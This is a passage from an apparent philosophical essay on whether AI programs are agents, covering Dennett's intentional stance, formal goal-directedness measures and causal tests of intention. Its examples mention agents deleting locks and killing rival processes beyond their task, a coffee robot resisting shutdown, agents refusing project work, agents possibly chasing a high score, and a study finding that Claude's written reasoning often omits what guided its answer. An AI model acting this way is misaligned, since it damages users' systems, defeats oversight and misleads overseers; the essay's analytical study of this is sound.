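It is also hard to say which humans are responsible. In the sales-report example, a manager asks for the report, one company trained the model, and another wrote the software that gives it access to the database. If the program deletes the lock and corrupts the data, the manager set the goal but probably knew the least about the danger. Fernández-Macías includes those who set the parameters, so his rule also covers both companies, but it gives no way to divide the blame among the three.

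Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap", because sometimes nobody can predict or control their behaviour well enough to be fairly blamed for it. Denying that the machines are agents doesn't close the gap, since an unpredictable instrument would create it too. A better answer is that a company which deploys an unpredictable system takes on the risk. That answer supports much of what Fernández-Macías says about responsibility, but it doesn't depend on his definition of agency.

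### Agency as a profile

Both Dung and Chai and Railton avoid making agency depend on one decisive feature. Chai and Railton list seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser extent:

1. representing its surroundings, its own state and the behaviour open to it
2. having or acquiring goals, and using its resources to pursue them
3. estimating how valuable each possible behaviour would be
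4. choosing and starting a behaviour on that basis
5. planning over time and monitoring itself
6. learning when results differ from what it expected
7. doing all this more or less without outside control

A sponge larva has a modest profile. It can swim towards light, dodge threats and find a place on a reef to settle, but it can't plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks for dust has a modest profile too. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either some claim to agency, as long as we remember how limited it is. A grain of sand in a current has no agency, even if it follows the same path as the larva.

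Originating goals combines two items on this list, the ability to acquire goals and independence from outside control. An AI agent can plan and learn well while someone else sets its final goals. On this account, such an agent has a good deal of agency but lacks one important part of it.

Dung's five dimensions are easier to use for scoring, because most of them come with examples of lower and higher levels. A system is goal-directed at the lower level if attributing a goal to it helps us predict, understand or control its behaviour, and at the higher level if it works out which actions lead to which outcomes and how valuable those outcomes are. A system has some autonomy if it can start acting without being prompted, and more if it learns and develops new goals. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without somebody else's help. Planning requires a learned understanding of which steps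 serve a goal. Intentionality means acting for reasons, and Dung proposes that this involves having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them.

Here is how the Linux out-of-memory killer, a language-model agent and a hired worker might score:

| Dimension | Out-of-memory killer | Language-model agent | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal at most: it restores free memory, but its formula already predicts what it will do | Clear at the lower level, and probably present at the higher one | High |
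| Autonomy | It acts without a prompt, but learns nothing | Somebody has to start it; it has learned a great deal, but others set most of its final goals | High, including new final goals |
| Efficacy | Low: it acts directly, but only on one machine | Low to moderate: it acts through software, often under supervision | High |
| Planning | None | Present, over hours of work | High, over months or years |
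| Intentionality | None | Disputed: it writes out reasons, but they may not be what guides it | Present |

The out-of-memory killer is in one respect more autonomous than the language-model agent, because a memory shortage starts it without anyone giving it a task. But a programmer can easily remove this difference by writing a timer that starts the language-model agent every morning, which suggests that starting without a prompt is a rather superficial kind of autonomy. The upper part of the dimension, where Dung places new goals, is closer to what Fernández-Macías has in mind.

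On Dung's account, the inability to originate goals would lower a system's score on autonomy and leave the other four dimensions unchanged. The worker's ability to originate goals therefore gives him more autonomy, but doesn't make him the only agent of the three. If an employer could stop him from ever forming a new final goal, the worker would lose part of his agency. He could still plan, act for reasons and get past a locked door, so it would be strange to say that he no longer acted at all.

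A defender of the stricter view can object that scoring a system on a list assumes that no item is essential. A car without an engine still scores well on seats, wheels and doors, but it can't do what we need a car for. A system without goals of its own may similarly lack something essential to agency. We can't assess this objection without knowing what we need the concept of agency for. Someone protecting a server will care most about efficacy and planning, because a program with both can do serious damage on anybody's behalf. Intentionality will matter more to someone deciding whether a system deserves blame, and perhaps so will whether its values are its own.

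Dung accepts that the concept serves different purposes, and gives this as the reason for using several dimensions. However, the profile leaves some old disagreements unresolved. Two people can agree on every entry for the language-model agent and still disagree about whether to call it an agent. They would then know that their disagreement was about the word, or about which purpose matters, and not about what the program can do.

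In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle challenge the assumption, which also underlies such profiles, that agency is a property only of individuals. The refusals at Anthropic illustrate why this matters. Testing each AI agent alone might have found only an occasional doubt, but the shared notebook allowed that doubt to stop the whole project.

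## The view that agency is the description that predicts best

Daniel Dennett thought that people who disagree about whether to call a program an agent should ask which description predicts its behaviour best. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he used the term "intentional system" for a system that we can reliably predict from its supposed beliefs and desires.

### Three ways to predict a machine

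Dennett called each way of predicting behaviour a stance. Someone who takes the physical stance works from the laws of physics and the state of a thing's parts, as we would with a rock sliding down a slope. Someone who takes the design stance ignores most of the parts and assumes the thing will do what it is for. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, a set of teaching notes, gives the example of a clockwork clock. We could calculate from its springs and wheels that it will show five o'clock in 15 minutes, but it is easier to assume that it will tell the time, as it was built to do.

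Someone who takes the intentional stance asks what the thing wants and believes, works out what would be rational for it to do, and predicts that it will do that. People playing a chess computer rely on this stance because they can't trace its circuits or code during a game, but they can look for its best move. Dennett reckoned that this usually rules out only 90% of the legal moves, leaving three if there are 30, but the player can do it without knowing how the machine works inside.

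A script that deletes any lock file more than an hour old is easy to predict from the design stance, since anyone can read the rule. The design stance works much less well for a language-model agent, because training produced its network and nobody wrote rules that an observer could read. An observer can often predict such an agent more easily by supposing that it wants a sales report published by nine and has noticed that the database it needs is locked.

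Dennett counted even a thermostat as an intentional system, though only just. We can say it closed its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted the room to be at 65, and thought closing the switch would warm it. But the rule "below 65, close the switch" predicts the same behaviour and is just as short, so describing the thermostat as wanting something has no advantage.

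In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett contrasted the thermostat with an animal that seeks food in many ways, each set off by different sensations. These behaviours all get the animal food, but a physiologist would probably find no other feature that they share and its other behaviour lacks. This helps to explain why William James's test works. The more means a system has to one end, the more mechanisms we can leave out of our description by mentioning the end.

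### What makes a pattern real

A description can be useful without being true, so Dennett needed to explain why successful prediction should be evidence of more than usefulness. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) begins with pictures made of 900 black or white dots. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If it shows alternating black and white bars, the sender can use a short rule instead. If nine of the dots are wrong, the sender can add a list of exceptions, at about ten bits each, and still need far fewer than 900 bits. But if each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, the rule saves no bits and the picture contains no bars.

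Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every item, whether or not anyone can think of that description. A being who could predict everything from physics would therefore not need the intentional stance, but the patterns it describes would still exist.

He then applied this criterion to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell turns off or stays off. A big enough arrangement of cells can do any computation, so one could play chess against itself. An observer could predict it perfectly by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who realised that it was playing chess could instead predict its next move by looking for a good one, and would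 usually be right.

In this example the observer can see every cell and knows the only law, so the intentional description does more than make up for missing information. It describes an order that is hard to see cell by cell, though predictions based on it are sometimes wrong, for example when the program plays badly.

### Why "genuine or only as if" is a poor question

In *True Believers*, Dennett compared two opposing views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that outsiders can make good guesses about. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on who is judging. He wanted a middle position, in which beliefs are objective but people can discern them only by using the intentional stance.

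Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is not one of its parts, but an engineer who knows where it is can predict when the chair will tip over. It would be odd to ask whether the chair really has a centre of gravity or only behaves as if it had one. Stephen Stich's critical essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as treating machines' beliefs the same way, settling the matter "pragmatically" without asking whether the object "really" has beliefs.

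Someone might say that the sales-report program only behaves as if it wanted to publish the report. They may mean that this description will sometimes predict wrongly, perhaps because the program would go on deleting locks after the company cancelled the report. That is a good objection, and we can test it by cancelling the report. But they may mean that the description would always predict correctly and the program still wouldn't really want anything. Dennett would ask what difference this makes, and someone who thinks that agency depends on what causes behaviour would answer that the difference lies in those causes.

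On Dennett's view, it doesn't matter who set the goal. Deep Blue was an agent when it played chess, because its opponents could predict it best by assuming that it wanted to win.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice of stance into a calculation. A device, in their sense, is a system that we describe directly by which outputs follow from which inputs. An agent is one that we describe by a goal and the assumption that it usually acts to achieve it. If the observer starts with no preference between the two, Bayes' rule gives:

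P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / (P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device))

"Agent" and "device" each cover many hypotheses here. The observer calculates P(behaviour | device) by working out how probable each device under consideration makes the behaviour, then averaging the results, giving more weight to devices that were more plausible beforehand. P(behaviour | agent) is a similar average over possible goals and error rates.

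On this view, whether a system is an agent depends on how well that description works compared with others, not on whether the system plans. The Go program AlphaGo includes a network that can play well by reacting to the position on the board, without searching ahead. The network can be described as a device, using a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, or more simply as an agent that wants to win at Go.

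Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving round a small maze with four coloured balloons. The triangle made no choices, since an experimenter could make it follow any path. As a device, it followed a table that gave a move for each combination of its last move and what was in front of it. With four possible last moves and six kinds of cell, the table has 24 entries, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible tables. As an agent, it wanted to reach one of the balloons. Converted into odds, their results were:

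| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 250 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 30 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

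The clumsy route is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach and the triangle had many more chances to go wrong. The random path shows that the calculation only compares two descriptions, since both predicted the path badly and the device description was slightly better.

The answers also depend on which hypotheses the observer includes. On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The agent description easily beat the device description if it allowed for a change of goal, but lost if it didn't. Similarly, avoiding walls wasn't on the list of four goals, so the wall-following path could not count as the pursuit of that goal. Orseau and colleagues considered the description "it wants to avoid walls" and found it less appealing than the simple rule for turning. They may well be right, but their calculation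 didn't compare the two.

### Five unfamiliar obstacles

The same method can show when getting past an obstacle is evidence of agency. Suppose a program meets five new layouts of files, locks and permissions, each with an obstacle to its task. In each layout it can remove the obstacle, go round it, wait or ask for help. The efficient option varies between layouts, and the program picks it all five times.

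Say that the agent hypothesis gives each of these choices a probability of 0.9. A device without a matching rule is no more likely to pick one option than another, so it gives each choice 0.25. The likelihood ratio for all five is

(0.9 / 0.25)⁵ = 3.6⁵ ≈ 605

An observer who began with even odds should now be 99.8% confident that the agent description is better. But if the device has a rule for each layout and follows it just as reliably, the ratio is (0.9 / 0.9)⁵ = 1, and the odds stay even after five successes. Success therefore supports the agent description only when the obstacle is unfamiliar to the device.

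A sceptic can always write down five rules that fit what the program did, but they are only one of 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sets, with one option for each layout, and no other set matches all five choices. An observer with no reason to expect that set should have given it about one chance in a thousand. Averaging over all 1,024 sets returns the probability of each choice to 0.25 and the ratio to 605. The sceptic therefore needs an independent reason to think that the program already had the right rules.

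With language models, familiar advice in the training text is often such a reason. Testers have to invent layouts that this advice doesn't cover, and they can seldom check all of a model's training data to make sure. They also have to vary which option is efficient. If removal were the efficient option in all five layouts, the rule "delete whatever is in the way" would predict every choice, and an observer who suspected that rule from the start would learn very little.

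### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score instead of a choice between two labels. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's decisions by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random:

MEG(π, U) = max over π* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1 / |dom(D)|) ) ]

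The symbols mean the following:

- U is the utility function, which describes the suspected goal by giving each outcome a number.
- π is the system's actual policy, and E_π is the average over what that policy does.
- D is a decision, and Σ_D adds up the results for all the decisions.
- Pa_D is whatever directly influences the decision, such as what the system can observe at the time.
- |dom(D)| is the number of options, so 1 / |dom(D)| is the probability of guessing the choice at random.
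- π* is a model of how something pursuing U would behave. For each level of success there is such a model, the most random policy that reaches that level. "Max" means that we use the model that predicts best.
- log is the natural logarithm.

"Entropy" is a measure of randomness. Using the most random policy at each level of success avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does. It also allows for systems that pursue a goal without being very good at it.

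MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the formula with a mouse that has cheese either to its left or to its right. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best model gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives log(1/2) = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how well the goal predicts behaviour, even if the mouse acts against that goal.

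They also tested the measure on a program that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff while wind blew it off course. The score fell towards zero as they made the program act more at random. It also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to four, even though the program still played perfectly. Many policies achieve an easy goal, so success is weaker evidence that anything was aiming at it. For the same reason, a program that publishes its report on a quiet night gives weaker evidence that it was aiming to publish than one that does so despite three locks and a failed backup.

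MEG compares a goal with random choice, whereas Orseau and colleagues compare it with a device. A script with the right rule for each of the five layouts would score as high on MEG as a planner making the same choices. A high score therefore shows that the behaviour fits the goal and is unlikely to be chance, but a device could still have produced it.

Calculating the score requires first specifying which events count as decisions, what the options are, and which outcomes the goal might concern. It doesn't require knowing the exact goal, since the method can search a range of goals for the one that predicts best. But it does require being able to try out other policies in the same surroundings, so a log of what the system did is not enough.

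The choice of outcomes can change the score completely. If the outcome is the system's own actions, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score, because we can always suppose that the system wanted to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would be uninformative. The outcome may also need to include the instruction. In Anthropic's August runs, no single language would predict what all three copies of a model fought for, but "the language named in its instructions" would predict it well.

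One of their theorems shows that the measure is less useful for distinguishing a goal from a step towards it. Suppose the sales-report program can affect the report only by changing whether the database is open. The program then scores at least as high for opening the database as for publishing the report. To find out which of the two is its goal, a tester would have to give it another way to publish, such as a backup, and see whether it still opens the database.

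### Dependence on the observer's frame

All these calculations begin with choices an observer makes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that this is unavoidable, because each of its four conditions for agency depends on such a choice. The physicist Niels Bohr noted that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A program with one fixed rule adapts if adapting means that its output changes with its input, but not if it means that the rule changes.

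Goals are the hardest condition to define. We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone it is a rock. A utility function that gives every outcome a value of zero is consistent with any behaviour. If attributing a goal to something is an arbitrary choice, then whether it is an agent also depends on that choice.

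But an answer can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. Someone walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and both are facts. The paper suggests that observers might choose frames by their predictive or explanatory power. That would deal with most of its odd examples. Saying that the rock wants to convince us doesn't help us predict where it will roll. The zero utility function favours no option, so it gives each choice in the five layouts a probability of 0.25, and the five choices together are 605 times as probable under the agent hypothesis.

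Observers also start with different opinions about whether a system is an agent, so Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective. More evidence reduces the difference. Someone who began at 1,000 to 1 against the agent description would still be slightly against it after successes in five layouts, but after five more the odds would be about 366 to 1 in favour.

Dennett conceded that two people could interpret someone's beliefs and desires differently, both predict well over the long run, and still disagree about some crucial decisions, with no deeper fact to settle which of them was right. Each would treat the other's successes as noise. This could happen with OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident. "They wanted to solve the tasks" and "they wanted a high score" might each predict most of what they did, with different exceptions. Millhouse (2021) proposed a stricter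 criterion, that a pattern is real only if a short program can translate the system's physical states into it. This would exclude contrived interpretations, but two rival interpretations could both meet it.

### Mice, stones and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are variations on MacDermott's mouse. In one, there is no cheese in the maze, so a mouse looking for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

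In each case, the choices make no difference to the outcome, so the MEG score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues say that the score measures the evidence for goals, and that a lack of evidence doesn't mean a lack of goals. The objection would be serious if the score instead measured how much the mouse wants cheese. Finding out whether a mouse wants cheese requires a maze that contains some.

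It is harder to say exactly what a goal includes. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, now or later. Rajcic and Søgaard raise the same problem for a language model that stops others from getting administrator access to a server. Its goal might be to keep out everybody or only its rivals, permanently or only until its work is done. A tester could distinguish these possibilities by letting in someone who doesn't affect the task, or by ending the task and seeing whether the model restores access. Every test leaves further possibilities open, so we can only narrow the goal down. Dennett would add that if two goals lead to the same behaviour in every possible layout, it makes no difference which we attribute.

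Their other main objection concerns several agents at once. If two mice compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, which depends on what the other expects of it. The amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions and quickly becomes unmanageable. So nobody can simply apply MEG to the August runs, where three agents were reacting to one another for hours. This difficulty doesn't show that the mice have no goals, and people predict each other without following such reasoning very far.

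Rajcic and Søgaard think that the measures show how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. They don't claim that the measures are useless, but they would rather watch agents interact in realistic simulations. Dennett could accept most of this and still call the fit objective. In *Real Patterns*, he wrote that a sailor off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas. The fit is a relation between the chart and the coast, but the sailor doesn't decide how well a given chart fits.

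### People's readiness to see purpose

A different worry is that people see purpose where there is none. In a study published in 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 women students a silent cartoon of about two and a half minutes and asked them to write down what happened. In the cartoon, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move in and around a rectangle with a side that opens and closes like a door. Only one student gave a geometrical description. The others described living beings, usually people, and many told a story in which the large triangle was a bully.

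This readiness starts early. György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues (1995) repeatedly showed 12-month-old infants a small circle that jumped over a barrier to reach a large circle, until the infants lost interest. Other infants watched the same jump with the barrier off to one side, so that the circle had nothing to jump over. The researchers then took the barrier away. In some scenes the small circle made its usual jump, and in others it went straight across.

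Infants usually look longer at what surprises them. Those who had seen the circle clear the barrier looked longer at the old jump than at the straight path, although the straight path was the new movement. Infants in the comparison group showed no such difference. Gergely and colleagues concluded that one-year-olds already take the intentional stance, expecting a thing with a goal to reach it by the most efficient route available. The agent hypothesis makes the same assumption about the five layouts.

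These shapes wanted nothing, so an opponent can say that the intentional stance reveals more about people than about what they are watching. But Dennett judges a description by whether its predictions succeed, not by how naturally it comes to people. He made this point about astrology, whose followers see elaborate patterns in events. He wrote that people have got rich by selling those patterns to others, but nobody has got rich by betting on them.

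Heider and Simmel's triangles would fail the test if an experimenter drew a new wall across the large triangle's path, because the triangle would pass straight through it. The description "it is chasing the small one" works only because the psychologists planned the movements, and only for the film they made. But we can put a new wall in front of a software agent and see whether the description still holds.

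The worry does apply to anyone who reads transcripts after the event. Anthropic's phrase "turf war" makes it easy to imagine three angry rivals, and the story becomes more vivid when an agent calls its own script a "reaper". Once readers have such a story in mind, almost anything the agents do next will seem to fit it. To guard against this, researchers can ask observers to write down their predictions of what an agent will do before each new layout is run, then compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule.

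## The view that agency lies in what causes the behaviour

On the causal view, agency depends on why a program does what it does. Someone could correctly predict everything the program does and still not know this. Two programs could shut down the same rivals in the same circumstances, yet only one might be acting, because only its behaviour was caused by something like a desire or an intention.

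### Reasons as causes

Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), identified intentional actions as those for which we can ask people "Why?" and expect a reason. The question doesn't apply if they reply that they didn't know they were doing it. One of her examples is a man working a pump. He moves his arm to pump water, pumps to fill a house's tank, and fills the tank to poison the people inside with water he knows is contaminated. His arm also casts a shadow on some rocks, but he isn't moving it for that purpose.

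An AI agent can usually produce a similar series of reasons: it ran a command to end a process, ended the process to free memory, and needed the memory to finish a report. But a language model can write plausible reasons for almost anything, so we also need to know whether the reasons it gave affected what it did.

Donald Davidson made this point about people in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* illustrates it with Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes Gus will give him one. Larry might also want a bottle of cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would give him a reason to go, but he went for the haircut. Davidson argued that we can explain the difference only by saying that the desire and belief about the haircut caused him to go and those about the soda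 did not.

The sales-report program could be in Larry's position. Suppose its instructions tell it to publish the report and to clear out old lock files, and it deletes a lock that is both old and in the way. Its written explanation may name the wrong reason. Anthropic researchers tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

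Some philosophers deny that reasons are causes, and explain actions by their goals instead. They can answer Davidson by asking what the person would have done in different circumstances. In the encyclopedia's example, Mary eats asparagus that is both healthy and delicious. If she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but not if it had no health benefits, she is eating it for her health. If the program would have left a new lock in place even though it was in the way, its goal was to tidy up. If it would have left an old lock in place on a database it didn't need, its goal was the report. Both sides need to know what the program would have done in other circumstances, and we can test that without settling which side is right.

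### Causes of the wrong kind

Davidson himself found a serious problem for the causal view. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and danger. He knows he could do this by loosening his grip, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to loosen, but he didn't let go intentionally. In another of Davidson's examples, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death.

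Philosophers call these deviant causal chains, and software could have them too. Suppose an AI agent has the goal of stopping a rival, and writes such a long plan that its log fills the disk, which crashes the rival before the agent has carried out any of the plan. The goal caused the crash, but the agent didn't crash its rival intentionally, just as the climber didn't let go intentionally.

One reply is that an intention must cause the movement directly, with nothing like nervousness in between. Another is that the movement must be sensitive to the situation. The climber's grip would have loosened in the same way if the rope had been stickier, or if he had noticed a safety latch on his belt. The agent's log would have been just as long if the rival had been using a different disk. An agent intentionally ending its rival would try another command if the first one failed, and would stop if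 it learned it had the wrong process.

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt objected that causal theories identify an action by what happened before it, although a person may lose all connection with a movement once it has begun. He thought a movement is an action only if the person guides it while it is happening. As Carter explains, Frankfurt called behaviour purposive if it compensates for interference, much as Nagel's criterion of persistence requires. But purposive behaviour isn't always action. The widening of a person's pupils when the light fades is purposive, but the person doesn't guide it.

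Guidance doesn't require constant intervention. Frankfurt's example is a driver coasting downhill who is satisfied with the car's speed and direction. He may never touch the controls, but he is guiding the car because he is ready to correct it. An AI agent that watched a rival process shut down, ready to end it itself if the shutdown stalled, would be guiding the rival's removal in the same way. If the Linux out-of-memory killer ended the rival while the agent was busy with something else, the removal would be more like the widening of a pupil, which a person doesn't guide.

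Frankfurt didn't think guidance required reflection or reasoning. On his view, a spider acts when it walks across the floor, but not when a boy moves its legs with strings. It is still hard to say when guidance belongs to the whole creature and when it belongs only to a mechanism inside it. This is harder for software, where it is already unclear which parts count as the system.

### Changing what an action does

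*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Some prediction-based measures could wrongly count the rock as an agent, but this definition excludes it by considering what the rock would do in a different pipe.

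Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse sets off to the right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it sets off to the left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. The two figures change places, so a mouse that knew about the ice would set off to the left in order to end up on the right. A mouse with a habit of going right would not.

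We can apply the method to a program that ends a rival process. The variables are whether the program ends the rival, whether enough memory is free, and whether the report appears. Each variable has a mechanism, which is the rule that determines it. The mechanism for memory might be "ending the rival frees 5 gigabytes", and the mechanism for the program's choice is its policy. The experiment then goes as follows:

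1. Specify how to measure and alter every variable and every mechanism. Without this, the later steps have no definite result.
2. Vary one thing at a time, holding the rest fixed, and record what changes. In some runs, ending the rival frees its memory. In others, the memory stays locked until the machine restarts. If the program ends the rival only in the first kind of run, its policy depends on what ending the rival does.
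3. Find out whether the program values the memory for itself. Make the report so small that it needs no extra memory, and repeat the previous step. If the program no longer cares whether ending the rival frees memory, memory was only a means. If it still ends the rival to get the memory, it values free memory whatever happens to the report.
4. Make the choice ineffective, for instance by having the rival restart at once whenever the program ends it, and then vary how much memory the report needs. An agent should stop responding to such changes, because it can no longer do anything about the report. If its policy keeps changing, something other than the consequences is changing it.
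5. Label the variables. A choice that passed these tests is a decision, and whatever the program valued for itself is its goal. Decisions that serve the same goal belong to the same agent.

The most informative question, in the second step, is whether the program would still end its rival if doing so no longer freed the memory. If it would, it may be following a fixed rule, but it may also have been trying to stop the rival for some other reason, or may not have noticed the change. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents know about each change and always choose the best policy, but real programs often don't.

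A test can also miss an agent if ending the rival program neither helps nor harms it, because the agent then has no reason to stop. A better test reverses the effect, so that ending the rival locks the memory, while leaving the rival alone lets it finish and release the memory. A program that seeks memory should then protect its rival, at least until the rival has finished.

The labels depend on which variables we include. If nobody measures whether the report appears, the method labels memory as the program's goal. It can also mistake several agents for one when they share a goal. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, it counts a person and a robot as one agent because both serve the person's preferences. It would presumably do the same with many copies of a model working for the same result.

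### Changes made by training and changes made during a run

A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room gets cold. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process adapts when actions start to have different effects, but the trained policy usually does not, because it is frozen.

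Two different experiments could therefore show that a model leaves its rival running when ending it would free no memory. In the first, we train one copy of the model on servers where ending a rival frees memory and another on servers where it doesn't. If the copies learn different policies, that shows only that training adapts the policy to the server. In the second, we take a single trained model, leave its weights (the numbers set during training) unchanged, and put it on a server where the memory stays locked. If it then leaves the rival running, it has adapted during the run.

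The speed of adaptation also matters. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues borrow a scale from Dennett that runs from creatures that adapt only by evolution to those that adapt by experience, by planning and, at the highest level, by learning from others. They place language models at the highest level because they can learn from a prompt. A program that ends one rival program, finds that this frees no memory, and leaves the next one running has learned from experience. One that reads about the problem in the server's manual and never ends a rival has done better, because it changed its behaviour before the bad result occurred.

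An opponent can reply that the model hasn't changed its policy. Training may have given it a complicated fixed policy that includes the rule "If you read in the manual that the memory will stay locked, spare the rival". The manual is then just another input, and the model's response to it is no more an adaptation than the thermostat's response to a cold room. This is a fair point about the formal definition, which separates a policy from the information it uses. But a person's policy is also fixed if we describe it broadly enough to include every possible piece of news as an input. The reply is stronger when training could easily have prepared the model for the news.

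Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that agency requires control, that control requires owning the mechanism behind one's actions, and that a system comes to own its mechanism by learning. His example is a simple program that must block an attacker. The attacker shows an arrow before each move, and at first the program has no information about what the arrows mean. As it learns from its successes, control passes gradually from the designers to the program.

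If Räz is right, training could be part of what gives a model agency, whereas on Kenton's account a model frozen after training is usually not an agent. But Räz claims only that learning is necessary for agency. A model trained to delete every lock it meets has learned to do so, but that hardly seems enough to make it an agent.

### Means, side effects and ends

Even a system that adapts to the consequences of its actions doesn't intend all of them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a test for which ones it intends. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under another action would have made that action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. He wouldn't start the fire if the money were coming anyway, but he still would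 if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

In symbols, with U for expected utility, the main condition is:

U(what the agent did) ≤ U(the alternative, with the outcome fixed as if the agent had not changed course)

Suppose publishing the report is worth 10 to a program, and ending its rival lowers that value by 1 because it risks damaging the server. Ending the rival is worth 9, and leaving it alone is worth 0 because the report will fail. If the rival were going to stop anyway, leaving it alone would be worth 10, more than the 9 from ending it, so the program intends to stop the rival. Ending the rival also means losing its log file. If only the file were going to be lost anyway, leaving the rival alone would still be worth 0, so losing the file is a side effect.

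This account of intention also covers the means to a goal. A coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off intends to stay on, because it needs to be on to fetch the coffee. Ward and colleagues proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision affects the outcome and the outcome affects something the agent values. The rival's log file meets the first condition but not the second.

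The test can separate explanations that look alike in a single run. Recall the program that deletes a large folder and thereby crashes a rival. It may have wanted to stop the rival and use its memory, to free disk space, or to stop the rival for its own sake, or it may have a fixed rule of deleting such folders. We can guarantee one outcome at a time and see whether the program still deletes the folder:

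| Why it deleted the folder | The rival will stop anyway | The memory will be free anyway | The disk space will be free anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the rival was a means to memory | Spares it | Spares it | Deletes it |
| Stopping the rival was a side effect of freeing disk space | Deletes it | Deletes it | Spares it |
| It wanted the rival stopped for its own sake | Spares it | Deletes it | Deletes it |
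| It has a fixed rule | Deletes it | Deletes it | Deletes it |

Each explanation predicts a different row, so these three changes are enough in principle to tell them apart. This is harder in practice because more than one explanation may apply to a program at once, and the results will vary between runs.

On a simpler definition, an agent intends an outcome if it wouldn't have acted without affecting that outcome. This definition can also fail when the agent has several reasons to act. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) imagine a man called Louis who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him, and if either of them were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other. On the simple definition, he therefore intends neither death. The solution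 is to look for the smallest set of outcomes that would remove his motive if they were all guaranteed. Here the set contains both deaths, so he intends both. If only Rufus's death were worth anything to him, the set would contain that death alone.

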